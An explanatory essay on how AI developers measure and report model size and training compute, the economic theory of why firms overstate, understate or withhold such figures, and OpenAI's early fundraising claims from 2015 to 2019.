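# How AI developers' incentives shape their claims about model size and training compute

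## How model size and training compute are measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence describe their models partly by scale, which includes how many adjustable numbers a model contains, how much text it was trained on, how much computing the training took and what that computing cost. Since 2015 they have given such figures to donors, investors, customers, journalists and governments, but have often declined to disclose them. The figures can affect a developer's money, reputation and legal duties, so it may gain from quoting a large figure, a small one or none. It can usually do this without saying anything false, because the several measures in common use do not rise and fall together, and how large a model looks depends on which one is used.

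Most of the disputed figures concern large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. "Large" has no official meaning. Lohn (2023) points out in *Scaling AI* that people use the word for the number of parameters, the memory a model occupies, the computation used to create it or the cost of that computation.

### Parameters

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that training turns little by little until the model's predictions improve. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and engineers need it because it determines how much memory a machine must have to hold the model. It doesn't measure how much training the model received. A smaller model can outperform a larger one if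 its developer trains it for longer on more text, which is why Lohn prefers training compute for comparing models.

Parameter counts became harder to interpret once developers adopted a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or a fragment of one). In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is split into blocks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes: its total parameters, all of which must be stored, and its active parameters, the smaller number it uses on any one token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, selects eight of 384 experts for each token and also uses one that is always on. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, give its size as 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, so it uses about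 3 percent of its parameters on each token. The proportion is similar in its successor, Kimi K3, which was the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) when it came out in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3 at 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters.

A model can have more total parameters than another but fewer active ones. Kimi K2 has 54 percent more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model whose design it follows, but 13 percent fewer active ones. Its developer, Moonshot, could accurately call it larger or smaller than DeepSeek-V3, depending on which count it used.

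The idle parameters still improve a model's predictions. Bai and colleagues trained a series of small models, holding the active parameters fixed and varying the number of experts. Models with more experts had lower prediction error for the same compute. To reach a given error, a model with 48 experts for every active one needed 1.69 times less compute than a model with eight for every active one. The sixfold increase in experts therefore helped, but much less than a reader used to dense models would guess from the total parameter count.

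Some researchers leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, when they count a model's parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that two of the best-known studies of model scale followed different conventions. The choice makes little difference for today's large models. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, the table has about 128,000 entries of 16,384 numbers each, or 2.1 billion of the model's 405 billion parameters.

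### Training tokens

Developers count training text in tokens, but the length of a token varies because each developer chooses how to split text. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a change of method that raised the average English token from 3.17 characters in Llama 2 to 3.94 in Llama 3. A trillion tokens of English therefore contain about 24 percent more text for Llama 3 than for Llama 2.

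A token count also doesn't measure how much of the text was new. Moonshot had a language model reword part of Kimi K2's training text and trained on both the original and the rewordings. Rewording worked better than repetition in a test on an early version of the model, where ten rewordings of the same material gave 28.9 percent accuracy on a quiz of factual questions, compared with 23.8 percent for ten repetitions of the original. K2's 15.5 trillion tokens therefore include some passages more than once, in different words.

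### Training compute and the formula C = 6ND

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same in print, is the speed of a chip.) Developers seldom count the operations one by one. They, and outsiders checking on them, use an approximation:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass through the network uses two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. In a mixture-of-experts model,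 each token uses only the active parameters, so N counts only those. *UberWeb* (2026) calls the formula the standard approximation and also uses the active count for N.

The approximation omits the compute used to compare each token with earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the training passages. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is small in wide models trained on short passages. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on passages of about 8,000 tokens, their fuller formula would add around 4 percent. More seriously, D usually covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. Compute for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, must be added separately.

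The technical reports for Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 give all the numbers the formula requires.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

For Llama, the calculation is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, and the result matches the figure Meta reports. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same number, but it also multiplied parameters by tokens, so its figure is not an independent check. For Kimi K2, the calculation is 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion.

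Kimi K2 has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Llama but took about a thirteenth of the compute. Moonshot could truthfully advertise K2 as far larger than Meta's flagship, and could also truthfully say in a press release about efficiency that it trained K2 with less than a tenth of the compute. A journalist who mistakenly put the total parameter count into the formula would get 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 32 times the correct figure, and would conclude that K2 took more compute than Llama.

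That error would also matter legally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is well above this threshold, while Kimi K2's pre-training compute is less than a third of it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters. The files contain no comparable record of the number of training tokens, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's figure. They can therefore only partly check a compute figure based on both numbers. For a closed model, which outsiders can use but not download, they may not be able to check it at all.

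A FLOP count doesn't measure how well the developer used the operations, so training compute is at best a rough guide to what a model can do. Moonshot, for example, adopted a training method called Muon because, in its earlier experiments, Muon had produced better results than the usual method with the same compute.

### GPU-hours, chips and gigawatts

Some developers report hardware use instead of operations. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most AI training runs. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the chip's top speed and its utilization, the share of that speed which the training program achieves. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in the main configuration each ran at about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 percent of its maximum. At that rate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 26 million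 GPU-hours, or 67 days of continuous work by all 16,384 chips. Other developers' utilization may be much lower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent in pre-training for the H800, the related chip on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. A reader who has only the GPU-hours and the chip model could therefore be wrong about the compute by a factor of two or more.

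The number of chips is an even weaker guide, because it doesn't show how long they ran or what they were used for. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs, but a third of them weren't used to pre-train the 405-billion-parameter model. Chip speed also varies between generations, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Companies don't always own the chips they use; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers.

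Gigawatts measure the electrical power that a company's computing capacity draws. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, which is growth of nine or ten times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the same capacity into chips and arrives at growth of about 17 times, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. The gigawatt figures understate the change in this case. Nobody can work out the size of a particular model from them either, because they combine all uses. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development and the other half to running its products for customers.

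All these figures describe capacity in use. A compute commitment is a contract or announced plan to obtain capacity in later years, though headlines give both in the same units. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's January 2025 commitment to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, more than five times what it had in use at the end of 2025. Such a plan can shrink, grow or be delayed, and no model has yet been trained on the part that remains to be built.

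### Dollars, and the computing behind the final run

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars in two steps. They divide the total FLOP by the number one chip actually performs in an hour to get GPU-hours, then multiply by the rental price of a GPU-hour, which they assume is $1.50 to $3.00. For the same number of operations, their ranges for price and utilization put the cost of Kimi K2's pre-training at about $3.6 million to $17 million. A dollar figure given without its assumptions is therefore uncertain by a factor of four or five, even when everyone agrees on what it covers.

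Different measures of training compute usually give different figures. The narrowest covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), for example, notes that the well-known cost figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek's base model excludes earlier research and experiments.

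Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. On these estimates, a company that quotes only its final runs would be reporting roughly a tenth to a quarter of what it spent on computing to develop its models. The estimates are uncertain because the MiniMax figure relies heavily on a guess about one video model, and Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware that the company owns. Final runs would probably make up a larger share if measured in FLOP, since experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Even with these caveats, final runs seem likely to account for less than half of the total by either measure.

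Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer checking its model against the 10²⁵ threshold must count more than the final training run, but not all of its R&D compute. For example, it must count the compute used to generate synthetic training text that it keeps private, including samples it discards. Moonshot would therefore have to count the compute it used to reword text if it kept the results private. Developers can omit exploratory research, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent and counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. A developer can thus lawfully report an accurate figure that is far below its R&D compute.

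### Which audience hears which measure

Practice varies, but each audience tends to get its own kind of figure:

- Donors hear about dollars and about computing still to be bought, since a laboratory that is asking for gifts may have no large model to describe.
- Investors hear about dollars and gigawatts, often next to sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that OpenAI presented its capacity figures together with revenue that rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion expected for 2025.
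- Customers hear parameter counts when the developer publishes them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement gives both the active and the total count in its first sentence.
- The press usually gets a single round number, such as total parameters, chips in a cluster or the cost of one run.
- Rivals read the technical reports, if there are any, for active parameters, tokens and utilization.
- Regulators in the European Union ask for FLOP.

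## Reasons to overstate, understate or withhold a figure

A developer that knows how large its model is can publish the figure, publish a different one or say nothing. Companies that sell shares face the same choice about their costs and forecasts, and economists have modeled it since the 1970s. These economic models are simple, and Verrecchia (2001) concedes in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the accounting research, that no single theory unites them. They are still useful for studying AI developers because their predictions depend on facts outsiders can often find out, such as whether the audience can check a figure and how much publishing it would harm the developer.

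### Why silence looks like bad news

If investors prefer developers that use more compute, and any developer can prove its figure for free, the developers with the largest figures will publish them. Investors will then conclude that a silent developer has a smaller figure, and will value it as if its figure were the average for the silent group. Every silent developer above that average would do better by publishing, and when those developers publish, the average falls again.

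Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the same process with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, an employer should assume that a student who doesn't has about 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then reveal theirs, the assumption drops to 2.45, and so on, until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing it. Economists call this unraveling, and Verrecchia traces it to work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981.

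Some developers of very large models publish neither parameter counts nor training compute, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for them. One doubtful assumption is that audiences notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many of the players facing them trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI news seldom get such feedback, since a withheld parameter count may never come out. A developer with a disappointing figure can therefore hope that silence will hurt it less than the theory predicts.

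Strong performers sometimes withhold figures too. Luca and Smith (2015), in *Strategic disclosure*, looked at which rankings 240 MBA programs displayed on their websites. The top schools were the least likely to display theirs, and the mid-ranked schools were the most likely. This fits a theory called countersignaling, in which those with a secure reputation set themselves apart by not trying to prove it. Schools that did poorly in the *U.S. News* ranking were also more likely to display a certification from another publisher, the Princeton Review. Similarly, a developer whose model has an unimpressive number of active parameters can emphasize the total number of parameters.

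### What disclosure costs

Verrecchia's 1983 model assumes that publishing a figure has a cost, c. Suppose investors would value a developer at x if they knew its figure, and every value of x from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A developer that publishes ends up with x − c, while a silent one gets the average value of the silent group, so a developer publishes only if x − c is higher than that average.

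The silent developers are the ones below some cut-off t, and their average is t/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of publishing (c) | Cut-off (t) | Share of developers that stay silent | Value investors put on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | all | 50 |

If publishing costs 10, a developer worth 15 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 5 and silence gives it 10. A developer worth 30 publishes and keeps 20. Investors infer from silence that a developer is worth less than 20. If publishing costs 50, even the best developer gains nothing by it, so nobody publishes and investors learn nothing from silence.

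Smith notes that a firm in this position would be better off if it could commit never to disclose. In the example with a cost of 10, four in five developers publish and bear that cost, which lowers the average developer's value from 50 to 42. A developer may therefore be acting sensibly if it adopts a rule of silence before it knows how its next model will turn out. If it keeps to the rule, its silence about a particular model is not evidence that the model is small.

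For an AI developer, c is largely the help that a figure gives to rivals. *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows, which can easily include technical details of models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that better designs and training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and cites an estimate that such advances halve the compute required about every eight months. A rival that knows a model's parameters, training tokens and performance can judge how efficient the developer's methods are and what budget it would need to match them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that unpublished methods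 widen the lead of the companies that invest most in compute, so a company that publishes too much may give away part of its lead.

Disclosing a figure also carries legal and political risks. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims. A token count reveals much less than a list of sources, but a very high one can prompt questions about where the text came from. A compute figure may show that a model has crossed a legal threshold, and critics can use it to estimate how much electricity the training used.

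Evidence from other industries suggests that firms do withhold information for such reasons. Smith cites research showing that firms frequently black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. In another study he cites, managers on conference calls sometimes refused to answer questions that asked for amounts of money, locations or times, which the researchers attributed to managers not wanting to reveal proprietary information.

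A common criticism of the 1983 model, which Smith also reports, is that the cost of publishing, c, is the same whatever the figure is. For AI developers it probably isn't, since legal duties and complaints about electricity fall mainly on the largest training runs. Suppose publishing is free for developers below 80 and costs 60 for those above. Developers between about 43 and 80 now publish. Those below 43 stay silent because investors would value them less if they published, and those above 80 do so to avoid the cost. Investors value a silent developer at 43, the average of the two groups combined. Smith mentions a similar result in a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, where a firm discloses only moderate values because good news may provoke someone to act against it. Under these conditions, a silent developer may have an unusually small model or an unusually large one.

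Rivals can also give a developer a reason to disclose information. According to Smith, this depends largely on whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A developer with a cluster that nobody else can afford may want to advertise it, because the news pleases investors and may persuade rivals to scale back. Proof that customers will pay for larger models would also please investors, but it would encourage rivals to build such models.

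### Figures that nobody can check

The models discussed so far assume that a developer can hide a figure but not falsify it. This assumption fits the parameter count of an open-weight model, but it fits poorly for token counts and the compute figures based on them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data. It concludes that an outsider with only the trained model would find it extremely hard to verify these descriptions, including basic statistics such as the number of training examples.

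Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the audience can't verify it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* shows that such claims reveal nothing about a number when the audience understands that the speaker always wants it to seem higher. If one claim raised the audience's estimate more than another, every speaker would make that claim, whatever the true number.

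A developer can convey more if its interests partly coincide with its audience's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only the range in which the number lies, and that closer interests allow more informative communication. Suppose that a figure may lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and that the developer wants investors to believe a number 10 points above the truth, perhaps because a bigger exaggeration would disappoint them later. In the simplest version of the model, the most it can credibly convey is whether the figure is above or below 30. A developer at exactly 30 would like investors to believe 40. Investors will guess either 15 or 65, depending on the message, and both are equally far from 40, so the developer has no reason to prefer either message. If it wanted to add 25 points or more, it could convey nothing. Smith notes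 that the ranges get wider toward the top, so speakers with better news are vaguer. One would expect them to make statements such as "far larger than our last model".

These results depend on the assumption that the audience knows the direction of the speaker's bias. A reader who takes a number at face value can still be misled, and the speaker faces no penalty for exaggerating unless someone exposes it later.

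Most company statements fall between provable figures and cheap talk, the case that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes. For example, an executive who misleads investors may face a securities lawsuit. Verrecchia observes that audited accounts can corroborate a manager's statements, but that the honesty of forward-looking statements is harder to assess. So there is more reason to distrust the parameter count of a promised model than that of a finished one.

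A speaker can also mislead with a true statement. Verrecchia describes a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share and says only that they will be at least $1. A developer could truthfully announce "more than a trillion parameters" without saying how few are active. In the disclosure models, a skeptical audience protects itself by assuming the least favorable figure consistent with the statement.

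### Signals that cost money

A developer can make its claims more believable by doing something expensive. Spence (1973) explained how this works in *Job Market Signaling*, using an example in which one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1, but the more productive ones do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Education identifies the more productive workers because it costs them less, even though in this example it doesn't make them more productive.

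Any developer can announce a parameter count at almost no expense, so the announcement can't show investors that its prospects are good. Building a large computing cluster can, if a developer with poor prospects would find it harder to raise the money. Investors have some reason to take the spending seriously, since Pilz and colleagues argue that those who invest the most in compute tend to reach new capabilities first. A commitment to buy compute is weaker evidence. If the buyer can cancel it or the seller is financing the purchase, a weak developer can sign one for little more money than a strong developer.

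Signaling can also waste money. If the two groups of workers in Spence's example are the same size, employers without a signal would pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, the productive workers have 1.25 left after paying for their education and the others get 1, so both groups are worse off. AI developers could similarly buy more compute than their models need if investors treated the spending as proof of quality.

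### One figure, several audiences

A published figure reaches people with conflicting interests at the same time. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can raise or lower the credibility of an unverifiable claim. In their model, a speaker's public claims are credible only if, whatever the truth is, the speaker's combined gains from telling it to both audiences outweigh the losses.

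A developer's public claims about model size can be credible even when its private claims are not, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. In private, a developer would always tell investors that its model is large and regulators that it is small, so neither should believe it. But suppose that looking large to investors is worth 3 to a developer with a large model and 1 to a developer with a small one, whose products would soon disappoint investors. Suppose also that looking small to regulators is worth 3 to the developer with the small model, which can't afford a compliance department, and 1 to the other. When both audiences hear the same claim, each developer gains 3 with one and loses 1 with the other by telling the truth, so both tell it.

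The result depends on those numbers. If looking large were worth 3 to both developers and looking small were worth 1 to both, each would claim to have a large model, and no one could learn anything from the public claim. Adding an audience can also destroy existing credibility, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a firm that could speak honestly to investors in private but cares more about discouraging a potential rival who hears its public statements.

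Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a company raises money from investors while competing with another producer. The company can't credibly tell the investors or its competitor in private how strong demand is. It can credibly give a range in public, because a high figure helps it sell shares while a low one restrains its competitor.

AI developers can partly escape this discipline because they don't have to give every audience the same measure. A developer that quotes dollars to investors, total parameters to customers and FLOP to regulators can overstate to some and understate to others without contradicting itself. The table shows which way each audience's likely response would push a developer. These directions are predictions from incentives, not evidence that any developer has acted on them.

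| Audience | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Up for computing still to be bought, down for resources in hand | A gift seems more necessary when the need is large and the means are small |
| Investors | Up for compute and capacity, down for the cost of a given result | Scale suggests a lead over rivals; low cost suggests profit |
| Customers | Up for total parameters, down for active ones | Size suggests quality; a low active count suggests cheap, fast answers |
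| Journalists | Up, or strikingly low | Extreme numbers make better headlines |
| Rivals | Withhold, or up | Details help them to imitate; a very large number may discourage them |
| Regulators | Down, or no more than the law requires | Legal duties may increase with compute |
| Governments offering land, power or subsidies | Up for planned capacity | A bigger project promises more jobs and prestige |
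| Copyright holders and environmental critics | Down, or withhold | Large figures suggest more copied text and more electricity |

### Innocent explanations, and how to tell them apart

Several of the incentives in the table could lead a developer either to overstate or to understate a figure, so almost any figure can be matched to an incentive after the fact. An incentive is therefore weak evidence of motive. Developers can also withhold figures or get them wrong for ordinary reasons.

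Security is one reason to withhold a figure. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a leading model's parameters are valuable enough to steal and that a growing number of statements treat protecting them as a matter of national security. Outsiders may also be able to infer details of a model's design from limited information, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A cautious developer might restrict all technical information instead of judging each item separately. The security argument is much stronger for parameters than for a compute total. A compute total wouldn't let anyone copy the model, although a hostile government might use it to estimate how much hardware it would need to build an equivalent.

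Honest developers may also count different things, such as total or active parameters, or they may not have a figure yet. A training run can fail, stop early or continue longer than planned, so a number announced in advance may prove wrong even if nobody meant to mislead. Smith explains a 1985 model by Dye in which investors can't distinguish a firm that has no information from one that is hiding it. If values again range from 0 to 100, publishing is again free, and 20 percent of developers have no figure, then developers that do have one withhold it if it is below about 31. Around 45 percent of the silent developers have no figure, and on average they are worth 50, but investors value every silent developer at about 31.

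Timing helps separate these explanations. Uncertainty about a training run ends when the run does, so it can't explain a developer's silence about a model already on sale. Verrecchia notes that proprietary costs may fade with time. A developer that stays silent to protect its lead should therefore be more willing to publish figures for models it has retired.

Selective silence also suggests a strategic motive. A genuine security policy covers flattering and unflattering figures alike, and ideally the developer adopted it before knowing the results. If a developer publishes its parameter count while it has the largest model and cites security only after a rival overtakes it, strategy is the better explanation. A strategic developer is also likely to change measures when the old one stops being flattering, whereas an honest developer says what it is counting and keeps the same measure from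 one model to the next.

A developer that withholds a figure because it fears rivals or thieves should be willing to give it in confidence to a regulator or auditor with good security, while one that fears regulation would resist. This test can't identify a developer that is hiding a small figure from its investors, because that developer might also be willing to tell a regulator.

The best evidence of why a developer withheld a figure comes when the figure later surfaces through a leak, a lawsuit or a regulatory filing. If a developer's withheld figures usually turn out less impressive than informed outsiders had guessed, it was probably hiding bad news from investors. If some are more impressive than the guesses and others less, it was more likely following a general rule. Forecasts allow a similar check, since a developer that makes honest mistakes about its future models should sometimes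 guess too low. Either comparison usually needs several figures from the same developer.

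## OpenAI's appeals to donors and first investors, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI's early fundraising is unusually well documented because its founders fell out. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman (then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator), the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk left the board in February 2018 and sued in 2024. Each side then published private emails and notes that helped its case, so people with a stake in the dispute selected much of the record.

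### The $1 billion commitment

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement, and Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its first public reply to Musk's lawsuit. The quotation in the body of the post leaves out the sentence "This is real", which Musk wrote about the commitment.

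The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. It said they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Journalists reported the pledge as money already given. On launch day Fortune (2015) wrote of "the $1 billion donated", and in July 2019 Fortune (2019) explained that OpenAI needed more money even with a "$1 billion endowment". By the time of the trial, the pledge was also being attributed to Musk alone. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had announced a commitment by Musk of as much as $1 billion, although the launch post gave no individual amounts.

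OpenAI probably meant the $1 billion figure mainly for researchers it wanted to hire. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing large counteroffers. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. A laboratory with $1 billion behind it could promise such raises more credibly than one with $100 million.

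Openness also helped with hiring. In the launch post OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later Sutskever wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". In its 2024 post OpenAI used this exchange to show that Musk had accepted less openness, but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. The email does show that Sutskever had a safety argument for secrecy three years before OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

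### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects, give the sums it actually received and spent.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |

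Contributions over the four years came to $130.5 million, or 13 percent of the $1 billion pledge, and nearly stopped afterward. OpenAI similarly reports receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The statement about spending a tiny fraction of the pledge proved accurate, since three years of expenses came to about 9 percent of it. Expenses fell in 2019 because most of the staff moved to a new company. But the nonprofit had no endowment, and at the end of 2018 it had $2.2 million more than it owed.

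Musk's share has been harder to establish. In March 2023 he said he had donated $100 million, and in May he told CNBC it was around $50 million. TechCrunch (2023) had by then examined the filings and could definitively trace only about $15 million to him, though the source of much of the other money was unclear. Under oath in April 2026 he put the figure at $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He also testified that his total contribution exceeded $100 million if one counted his reputation and other intangibles, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. The $38 million is plausible, because Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70 percent of the cash, and 70 percent of the 2016 and 2017 contributions is about $33 million. Musk also paid rent on OpenAI's offices after that.

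Elon Musk regularly donated $5 million a quarter. At that rate, he would have needed 50 years to give $1 billion. He stopped these payments in August 2017, during a dispute over who would control a proposed for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operations.

### From $100 million to billions a year

The $1 billion figure wasn't based on an estimate of how much computing OpenAI would need. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field mainly lacked ideas, and that massive clusters were well worth having but less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. A large cluster had previously only let researchers run more small experiments, he explained, but they had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single large experiment. As a result, he argued, a university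 could no longer keep up with Google, and neither could OpenAI with the hardware it had.

In July he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million in hardware and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

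That autumn Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would eventually need to raise $10 billion. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes, in which Musk warns that donors would run away when they saw such a figure and points out that people named on OpenAI's website hadn't contributed. According to the same notes, OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018, and more money wouldn't make the work go faster. OpenAI spent about a third of the $150 million that year.

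OpenAI's need for billions was a forecast about later years, though some of the founders described it as immediate. On December 17, 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later, Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI publicly argued for the importance of computing in May 2018, when it published *AI and Compute*. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from 2012 onward and concluded that the compute behind the largest results had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.5 months (later corrected to 3.4). AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, including the comparison with Moore's law, whose 18-month doubling time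 would have given only a 12-fold increase.

The post explains in detail how Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute. Where a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations. Otherwise they converted GPU time into operations, usually assuming 33 percent utilization. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system at the start of the trend, the first method gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second 5.0 × 10¹⁷. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and checked most of them with the researchers who had built the systems.

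The choice of systems and scope is more open to question than the arithmetic. The post describes its measure as the compute used to train a single model, but its figure for a 2016 Google project covers 12,800 small networks that Google trained while searching for a good design. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the compute of the published training run by about 32 to allow for the larger amount of data behind the commercial version. Both choices raise points late in the series, which makes the trend steeper. They don't affect the 300,000-fold figure, which compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017.

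Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, but that cost would eventually limit it. The trend did slow, and researchers who used similar methods on a larger set of systems, with data up to 2022, found a doubling time of 5.7 months. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

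The post's own numbers gave reason to expect a slowdown soon. Amodei and Hernandez put the hardware for the largest runs at less than $10 million and described the world's hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit. But the compute used in the largest runs was growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, if the hardware for a run cost $5 million in 2018 and chips got no cheaper, the hardware for a run in 2023 would have cost $500 billion. Cheaper chips would have postponed the limit by only a few years.

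OpenAI stood to gain from the post, which ended with an invitation to apply for jobs and appeared while Altman was trying to raise money. In late April 2018 Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Altman wanted to go ahead with a first round of investment within four to six weeks. A trend of rapidly rising compute would have helped OpenAI explain to investors why a research laboratory needed so much capital. However, none of the published emails connects the post with the fundraising. Readers could also check most of the post's calculations, which they could never do with the $1 billion pledge.

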